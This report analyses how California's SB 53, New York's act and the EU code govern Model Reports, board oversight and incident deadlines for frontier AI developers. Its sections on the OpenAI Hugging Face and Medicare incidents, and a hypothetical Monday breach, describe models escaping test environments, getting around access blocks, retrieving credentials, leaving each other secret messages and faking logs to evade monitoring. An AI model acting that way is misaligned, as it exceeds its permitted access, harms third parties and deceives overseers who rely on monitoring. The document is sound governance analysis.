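If the board must approve updates to a Model Report, it will see each new report before the AI Office does, but if an executive can approve them, the AI Office may learn of a changed risk assessment before the directors. Under the code, a board committee or another independent body should oversee the company's risk management, but the code does not specify who must approve a Model Report. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they confirm updates to the framework, but the code does not require them to do the same for Model Reports.

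### Redactions, publication and records

Developers may withhold parts of the Model Report from the AI Office only where national security laws require it. They can't remove trade secrets or details that might help an attacker. For example, if an American company tested its model against classified information about nuclear weapons, US law might forbid it to share the test questions. The name of the pathogen in the uplift study would probably stay in the report unless such a law covered it. The AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the AI Office receives, and developers can use a secure channel specified by the office to send it.

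Even with a ban on redaction, a report can be incomplete, because the developer decides which results are relevant and how much detail to include. In several places the code requires only a "high-level description". If a passage on future plans is short, an official could not easily tell whether the plans were simple or the company preferred not to describe them.

The public version can omit much more. Developers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, but they must include high-level accounts of the results and the safeguards. They need not publish a summary if it isn't necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer". To meet that second condition, the model must score no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase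 the risk, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it is materially riskier. A company's most powerful new model will therefore rarely qualify. The code sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

Developers must also keep records that the AI Office can request, including detailed descriptions of the model, the evaluations and the safeguards. They must keep these for at least ten years after putting the model on the market.

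Signatories must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, though they don't have to compile these in one file until the AI Office asks. If a board decided to delay a launch because of the uplift study, that would seem to be a key decision, and the board report might be the best evidence of the board's reasons. The ten-year period comes before this requirement in the code and may not apply to it, so a cautious company would keep both kinds of record for ten years.

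### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also require a developer to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. In September, it was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models without relying only on the companies' accounts.

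Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million, far more than either state can seek for a violation. A developer can also face a fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

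Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on August 24, 2026. Mondaq gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. In one, the AI Office asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients.

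The legal force of these letters is unclear. Mondaq describes such requests as binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under a separate part of the Act, which covers AI systems rather than models, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law.

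The requests followed security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office asked both developers for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These may be the same letters as the August safety requests, since Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described them in similar terms.

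Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the two incidents. The code has a related weakness, because a Model Report is due only when a developer puts a model on the market. If a model breaks out during internal tests, the AI Office may have the developer's framework but no report on that model. The office would then depend on incident reports, information requests and whistleblowers, for whom it has opened a reporting channel.

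Guidance on the code has grown during 2026 through the taskforce's discussions and a European Commission report published on October 28, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The code includes a standard form for the basic technical documentation that most general-purpose models need, but its safety chapter only lists what a Model Report must contain. GovAI found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Even if two companies ran the same uplift study, the AI Office might struggle to compare their reports.

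## What do boards receive, and what must they receive?

Directors can usually see any company record they ask for. Delaware law, which governs several of the largest AI developers, lets a director inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. A director who had heard of the uplift study could ask for the whole file, including the transcripts. But the director would have to learn of the study first, and neither the US laws nor the EU code expressly requires management to send directors the risk assessments it sends to officials.

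Some narrower duties exist. California makes large developers pass employees' safety concerns to the board, the EU code provides for an opinion on whether the company's risk controls work, and Delaware's courts expect directors to set up their own reporting system.

### Employees' concerns in California

SB 53's only express duty to inform directors is in its whistleblower provisions. In AGORA's copy of the law, a large frontier developer must run an anonymous internal channel for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use it to report a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update whoever made the report every month on its investigation, and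 share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the quarterly updates the channel's most important feature because they give the board an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That seems too generous, since the board hears only the concerns that someone submits. If the evaluators in the uplift case thought management had handled their result properly, directors would learn nothing about the study this way. But if one of them complained through the channel that the memo to executives understated the danger, the directors would have to see that complaint. The duty covers the disclosures themselves, so a summary by management would probably not be enough.

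Directors could still get the complaint late. A company that shared its disclosures on January 4 and next on June 30 would comply with a literal reading of the law, because it would have shared them once in each quarter. But directors would wait almost six months for a complaint that an evaluator filed on January 5, and the model might have been on sale for most of that time.

The company need not share a disclosure with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that disclosure. If the evaluator accused the chief executive of hiding the result, the other directors would still have to receive the complaint. But the exception does not forbid the company from showing the complaint to the chief executive, so the evaluator could not be certain that the chief executive would never read it. If every director were accused, the company would not have to share the complaint with any of them.

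Employees also take some risk by using the channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they can file a disclosure in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe it. The $1 million penalty doesn't seem to apply to a company that keeps disclosures from its board, because it covers the law's transparency chapter and the duty to share them is in the Labor Code. The institute puts the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at no more than $10,000 per violation.

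New York's final act appears to have no counterpart to California's whistleblower provisions. Employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's in some ways. For example, it covers contractors, who often test models for AI companies. But it does not require a company to pass whistleblowers' reports to its directors.

### Who reports to the board under the EU code?

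Signatories of the EU code must decide who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. Measure 8.1 of the code separates four jobs and describes who could hold them:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body
- **Ownership:** the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development
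- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or a similar independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate

The code refers to the "management body in its supervisory function" because some European companies have one board to manage and another to supervise. In an American company, the phrase would normally mean the board of directors.

In the uplift case, the head of research would be responsible for the risk, and the chief risk officer would monitor how the company assessed it. The head of internal audit, who neither built the model nor assessed its risks, might then check whether the evaluators followed the company's procedures and whether anyone had tested the safeguards, and report to the directors.

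This arrangement is a safe harbour, meaning the code presumes that a company satisfies the measure if it assigns the jobs this way, as appropriate to its risks. A company may divide them differently to suit its structure. The code does not specify how often the board must receive assurance or what the report must contain, so an auditor could honestly tell directors that the company's process was adequate without mentioning the uplift study.

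The code is more concrete for smaller companies, suggesting that their boards periodically assess the company's risk management, for example by approving the yearly assessment of its framework. It does not suggest this to large companies, although their boards need that assessment at least as much.

Boards must also monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board that took this duty seriously would want to know if evaluators had only four days to test for biological risks, even when the results looked reassuring.

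### The duty to set up a reporting system

Delaware's rules on what directors must know come mostly from court decisions. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the misconduct. The judge approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information.

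Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The *Caremark* judge called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case, and courts dismiss most such claims before trial. Directors still take them seriously, because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

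*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that shareholders could get past that early stage. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products. According to the complaint, managers had received several test results showing contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

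A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, which held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The court held that neither fact showed the board had a system for monitoring food safety. The case later settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

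For a frontier developer, catastrophic risk from its models seems just as central, though no Delaware court appears to have ruled on this. If it is, a company could send every required document to California, New York and the AI Office while its directors still failed in their own duty. To meet that duty, they would need something like a committee, a regular place on the agenda and a rule about which results managers must report. A board would probably meet this undemanding standard if it regularly read one paragraph on each major test, asked questions and recorded the answers, even if its judgement turned out to be terrible.

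The SolarWinds case shows how much weak reporting Delaware courts will tolerate. Hackers hid malicious code in the company's software and used it to get into its customers' systems. Shareholders alleged that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for more than two years before the attack. In 2022 a judge dismissed the claim because poor oversight did not amount to bad faith and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law. Delaware courts are reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to oversee business risks, as opposed to legal violations.

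SB 53 may make it easier to bring claims against an AI company's directors, because it turns a large developer's framework into a legal obligation. Directors who knowingly ignored signs that the company was breaking its framework would be ignoring a violation of law. Normally, only shareholders can bring such a claim. They do so on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

Not every developer is subject to Delaware's rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations. Meta was too in 2025, when the press reported that it was considering a move to Texas. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, and Mistral AI is a French company. xAI began as a Nevada corporation and now belongs to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Nevada generally holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing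 violations of law. Since 2025, Texas has let some companies set a minimum holding, of up to 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf.

### What companies promise their boards

Board reports are normally confidential, so outsiders mostly have to judge these arrangements from companies' public promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of 12 developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria. Three criteria directly concern boards: whether the company reports risks to senior management and the board, whether a board committee oversees risk, and whether another body outside the board oversees it.

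| | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |

The median risk governance score across all 12 companies was 20 percent. The scores measure published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

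OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75 percent on reporting, and xAI scored zero. But this criterion covers reports to executives as well as directors, so a company can score fairly well without promising to report anything to its directors. OpenAI and Amazon earned their scores for reports that go to recipients other than the board. OpenAI staff submit reports on what a model can do and on its safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Amazon, which scored 50 percent, reports dangerous test results to the executive in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

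Naver, a South Korean company, made a much stronger promise. Its board or the board's risk management committee makes the final decision on risk. This earned Naver 90 percent for board oversight, the same score as OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's framework mentioned review by "appropriate corporate governance bodies" but did not identify them. Meta's referred to a leadership team that makes decisions, and xAI's described no structured reporting to senior management or the board. Alphabet and Meta have board committees that oversee company risks in general, as large listed companies usually do. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied did not make clear whether those committees would see a result like the uplift study, who would send it, or whether they would see it before the model's release. Some of these companies have since changed their frameworks.

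### The dispute over OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's high score for board oversight partly reflects changes it made after a public failure. On November 17, 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days with a mostly new board.

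Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had voted to remove Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey described one such case in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. She wrote that Altman told directors in late 2022 that a joint safety board had approved three disputed features of GPT-4, but that when Toner asked for the documents, she found it had approved only one.

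Some of the directors' information came from inside the company without Altman's knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on second-hand accounts.

OpenAI's new board rejected the former directors' account. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. According to that summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct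 had not required his removal. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, later wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman forthcoming and that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

Both sides could be right about ChatGPT. Managers may have regarded it as a minor release of an old model, and directors as a new product they should have been told about. A rule on which releases managers must report would have settled this in advance. The GPT-4 allegation is more serious because it concerns a fact that a document could confirm or disprove. If the board had received the safety body's decisions directly, it would not have had to rely on the chief executive's account.

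### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The original nonprofit still controls it. OpenAI made commitments so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, would not object. Several of these commitments concern what directors know and what they can do about it.

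Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

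The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The business must give him everything it regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it shares with them about AI safety and security. This right to information is unusually broad, but it is limited to what the directors receive. If managers told the business's board nothing about the uplift study, this clause would not require them to tell Kolter. The committee would have to use its separate power to demand reports, and it would need to know or suspect that there was something to ask about.

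Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. In the passages quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised the restructuring, he does not name the models.

It is less clear what the committee hears without asking. On June 27, 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". According to Not For Private Gain, the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack.

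The group also found no evidence that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and without staff they would depend on the company's employees to explain a technical report or notice what was missing from it. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including Kolter, were to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. By September 2026, about a month before that deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director.

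In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, partly because it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The California attorney general may have trouble enforcing any internal review that only the older document promises. The commitments on the board's safety committee have a separate basis in OpenAI's agreement with the state.

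### Anthropic's board and trust

Anthropic has a second body that receives risk information, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to proceed. Before the company went ahead, they shared their decision with the board and the trust, along with the underlying report and any feedback from staff or outsiders. In the uplift case, directors could have read an evaluator's objections as well as management's conclusion. Anthropic scored only 25 percent for board oversight because it had no designated risk committee, but it was more specific than OpenAI about what directors would read.

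Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. Version 3 is built around Risk Reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months. A Risk Report explains how Anthropic's models could cause serious harm, what they are capable of, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It covers the company's models together, while each older report supported a decision about one model. Anthropic may redact the public versions, and outside experts review some of the reports.

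Directors can read at least as much as the public, and a Risk Report is probably longer and more thorough than most board papers. But a report every few months may not arrive when directors need it. If the company finished the uplift study just after one Risk Report and released the model before the next, the board would depend on whatever else management sent it. Outsiders also can't tell from a published Risk Report what directors asked about it or whether they changed any decision as a result.

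Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Under the old policy, a director could compare a test result with a rule about when to stop. The new policy leaves more to judgement, so directors have more reason to want to see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to send risk reports to a board committee. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it independently.

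Each company also agreed to designate an independent board committee that will "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will also receive reports from the internal and external auditors and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

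If the companies follow the clause closely, directors will hear from the people who run the safeguards as well as from the chief executive. That would be a considerable change for companies whose frameworks barely mentioned the board. But the clause does not specify how often the committee must receive reports, whether they must be in writing or what they must contain. It also does not define "independent". OpenAI could presumably give the job to its existing safety committee or to the audit and risk committee of its business, but only the safety committee has the power to halt a release.

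The accord has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it includes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies did agree at a December 3 meeting with officials to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027.

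That meeting is for reviewing the company's compliance with the accord. A committee could do that with a checklist, without seeing any test results. But a company that falsely claimed to have followed the accord could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

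## How quickly must an incident reach regulators, and when does the board hear?

A board committee that reads a risk report every three months can follow slow changes, but a developer may have only days to tell officials if its model breaks into another company's computers. The three regimes set different deadlines and count different events as incidents, so an event that a developer must report to the AI Office within days may not be reportable in California or New York.

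### What counts as an incident

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York's act uses the same definitions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
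- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that governments would learn little new from a law limited to disasters. They propose that developers report model theft and loss of control even when these cause no harm.

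The EU code comes closer to that. Samwald and colleagues list four groups of serious incident: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; and serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The model's part in the event can be indirect, and a signatory must report even a suspected link if the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right.

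Suppose hackers steal the weights of a developer's best model and no one is harmed. The code counts this as a cybersecurity breach, because its definition of exfiltration covers any transfer of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A signatory would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would not have to report the theft to California or New York, because their category for stolen weights requires that death or injury has already occurred, even though the thieves might be planning an attack with the model.

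This would probably be true even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion. A catastrophic risk has to involve the model itself doing something, such as evading its developer's control, and in this case people stole the weights. New York's act also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

The code also uses the term "near miss" for a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report, but it can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report or reassess its framework. Neither state's law has an equivalent.

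### When the clock starts

| Regime and type of incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses this risk |
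| EU, critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU, death | 10 days | The same |
| EU, other serious harm | 15 days | The same |

California's law does not define what counts as discovering an incident. This matters most for the deception category, which requires a judgement about catastrophic risk. A company could spend three weeks deciding whether a model's behaviour was serious enough, then argue that it discovered the incident only when it decided. The New York State Senate text makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours can start once the company knows enough to support a reasonable belief, even if it has not yet reached a conclusion.

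In the EU, the reporting period begins when a company has good reason to suspect that a break-in is connected to its own model, even if it has no proof. The company may have known about the break-in for days before it had any reason to suspect a connection.

The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports. The notice is required only for critical safety incidents. If a model put lives at risk but the event met none of the four definitions of such an incident, these two laws would not require the notice, though other laws might.

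The American reports need only the basic facts listed earlier, such as the date and a brief description. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

In its first report to the AI Office, a signatory must also identify the victims and the model, set out the chain of events, describe the evidence of the model's involvement and explain what it has done in response. It should include any action it thinks officials ought to take. If it does not yet know some of these details, it must say so in the report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the safeguards that failed and any related near misses.

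An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the risks, so the developer has some control over when the 60 days begin. Samwald and colleagues also state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report suspected incidents.

None of the three regimes sets a deadline for telling directors. The EU code makes executives responsible for managing the response to a serious incident. California requires companies to pass on employees' complaints every quarter, but this helps only if an employee has complained. A company can set its own deadline. If its framework promised to tell the chair of a board committee within 24 hours, for example, that promise would be enforceable in both states.

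### A breach discovered on a Monday

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, February 1, 2027, a developer's security staff discover that an unreleased model broke into another company's servers over the weekend and copied private files. The model was supposed to be solving programming tasks. It also altered its own activity logs so that the developer's monitoring would not flag its actions. No one was harmed, and the damage is about $5 million. The developer is subject to both state laws and has signed the EU code.

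Under the code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and the first report is due by Saturday, February 6. The code specifies business days for some other deadlines but not for this one, so the weekend appears to count. The code's commitment on incidents covers "the entire model lifecycle", though the company might object that the rules do not apply to a model it has never put on the market, and lawyers disagree on this point.

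In California and New York, whether the company must report the episode depends on the deception category. The altered logs are strong evidence that the model deceived its developer, and no one had designed the task to provoke this. The company still has to decide whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company reasonably concludes that it does not, it owes neither state an incident report.

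If the head of safety concludes at 15:00 on Wednesday that the event is a reportable incident, the New York report is due at 15:00 on Saturday, counting from that decision. But if the facts known on Monday morning already supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report is due at 09:00 on Thursday, only 18 hours after the decision. A cautious company would work to the Thursday deadline. California's report is due on February 16 if the company discovered the incident on Monday, or on February 18 if the discovery came on Wednesday.

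| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Thursday, January 28 | The board holds its regular quarterly meeting |
| Monday, February 1, 09:00 | Staff discover the breach |
| Tuesday, February 2, 09:00 | 24-hour notice in both states, if staff saw on Monday morning that the incident put lives at imminent risk |
| Thursday, February 4, 09:00 | New York report, on the earlier reading |
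| Saturday, February 6 | First EU report; New York report at 15:00, on the later reading |
| Tuesday, February 16 | California report, counted from Monday |
| Saturday, March 6 | First EU update, if the incident is unresolved |
| Thursday, April 29 | The board holds its next regular meeting |
| Friday, May 14 | Final EU report, if the company resolved the incident on March 15 |

Directors who learned of the breach only at their next regular meeting would hear about it 87 days after the staff did. By then, officials in California, New York and Brussels would already have their reports, and the AI Office would also have received an update.

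The directors would also have missed most of the decisions. In the first week, someone had to choose whether to shut the model down, what to tell officials and when to tell the company whose files the model had copied. The incident rules in all three regimes concern reports to officials, so when to warn that company depends on the developer and other laws. If the developer had planned to release the model in March, it might have done so before the directors knew about the break-in. A phone call to the committee's chair on Monday and a short special meeting that week would have avoided this.

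### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents, models working on tasks without continuous human direction, broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 but did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity on July 19. On July 20, staff found evidence linking the activity to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Counted from July 20, the public disclosure was faster than any of the deadlines for reporting to officials require, except perhaps the 24-hour one.

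But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, as described earlier, staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. On July 5, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The company now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it "missed and failed to act on" several of them.

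The discovery on July 5 might itself have been reportable in the EU, because the code's category of cybersecurity breaches is not limited to attacks on other companies. If this breach was serious enough, and if the rules cover models in internal testing, OpenAI's first report was due by July 10, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The AI Office might not have acted in time, but OpenAI's managers would have had to write down what had happened and why before that break-in.

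California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York's act was not yet in force.

Arnold and Llerena were less certain in July, when they checked whether the attack met each part of the deception category. The category exempts evaluations designed to provoke deception, but they thought OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, so the exemption arguably did not apply. They could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no one had said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They thought the hardest part to show was the required increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack had caused no injuries and limited financial damage.

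Some of the missing evidence came out after the hearing. On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI called the autonomous hacking abilities involved "a critical shift in the security landscape". After writing that, OpenAI would have some difficulty arguing that the incident showed no material increase in risk. The legal threshold for a catastrophe is still very high, and the state office may have been right, but the case for requiring a report was stronger at the end of August than when Snow testified.

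If SB 53 applied, OpenAI had to report to the state office as well as announce the incident publicly. Counted from July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the attack. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI says that the teams handling the response reported regularly to executive leadership, but the public still does not know whether the board's safety committee heard about the June alert.

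The outside review was not meant to answer that question. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. The outlet says the review covered June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives July 7 to 13. Neither period includes the warnings in May.

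### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found one in Australia. On June 18, an experimental model was researching public spending on medicines when a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information. The model got around the blocks and reached non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

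The Australian government criticised the delay more than the damage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released on November 23:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
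| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI's email arrived 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI apparently took up to 55 days to notice what its model had done, then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because the first depends on how well a company monitors its models. The government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, partly because OpenAI had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

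The state laws would probably not have required a report even if both had been in force. No one was harmed, the model evaded blocks belonging to the Australian government, and the deception category covers only deception of the developer. In the EU, the incident looks more like a reportable cyberattack. It is uncertain whether the code covers an unreleased model and a victim outside the EU. If it does, OpenAI's first report was due by August 17, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

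The position under Australian law is less clear. A briefing for ministers on September 18 stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. After the incident became public, the government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

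OpenAI's voluntary system did not lead it to disclose the case quickly either. On September 16, the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to cover the Medicare incident. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

The first account also seems to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and the ministers' briefing repeated this. But OpenAI later said, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Early reports will often contain such mistakes, which is a good reason to require updates, as the EU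 code does, rather than leave corrections to the company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

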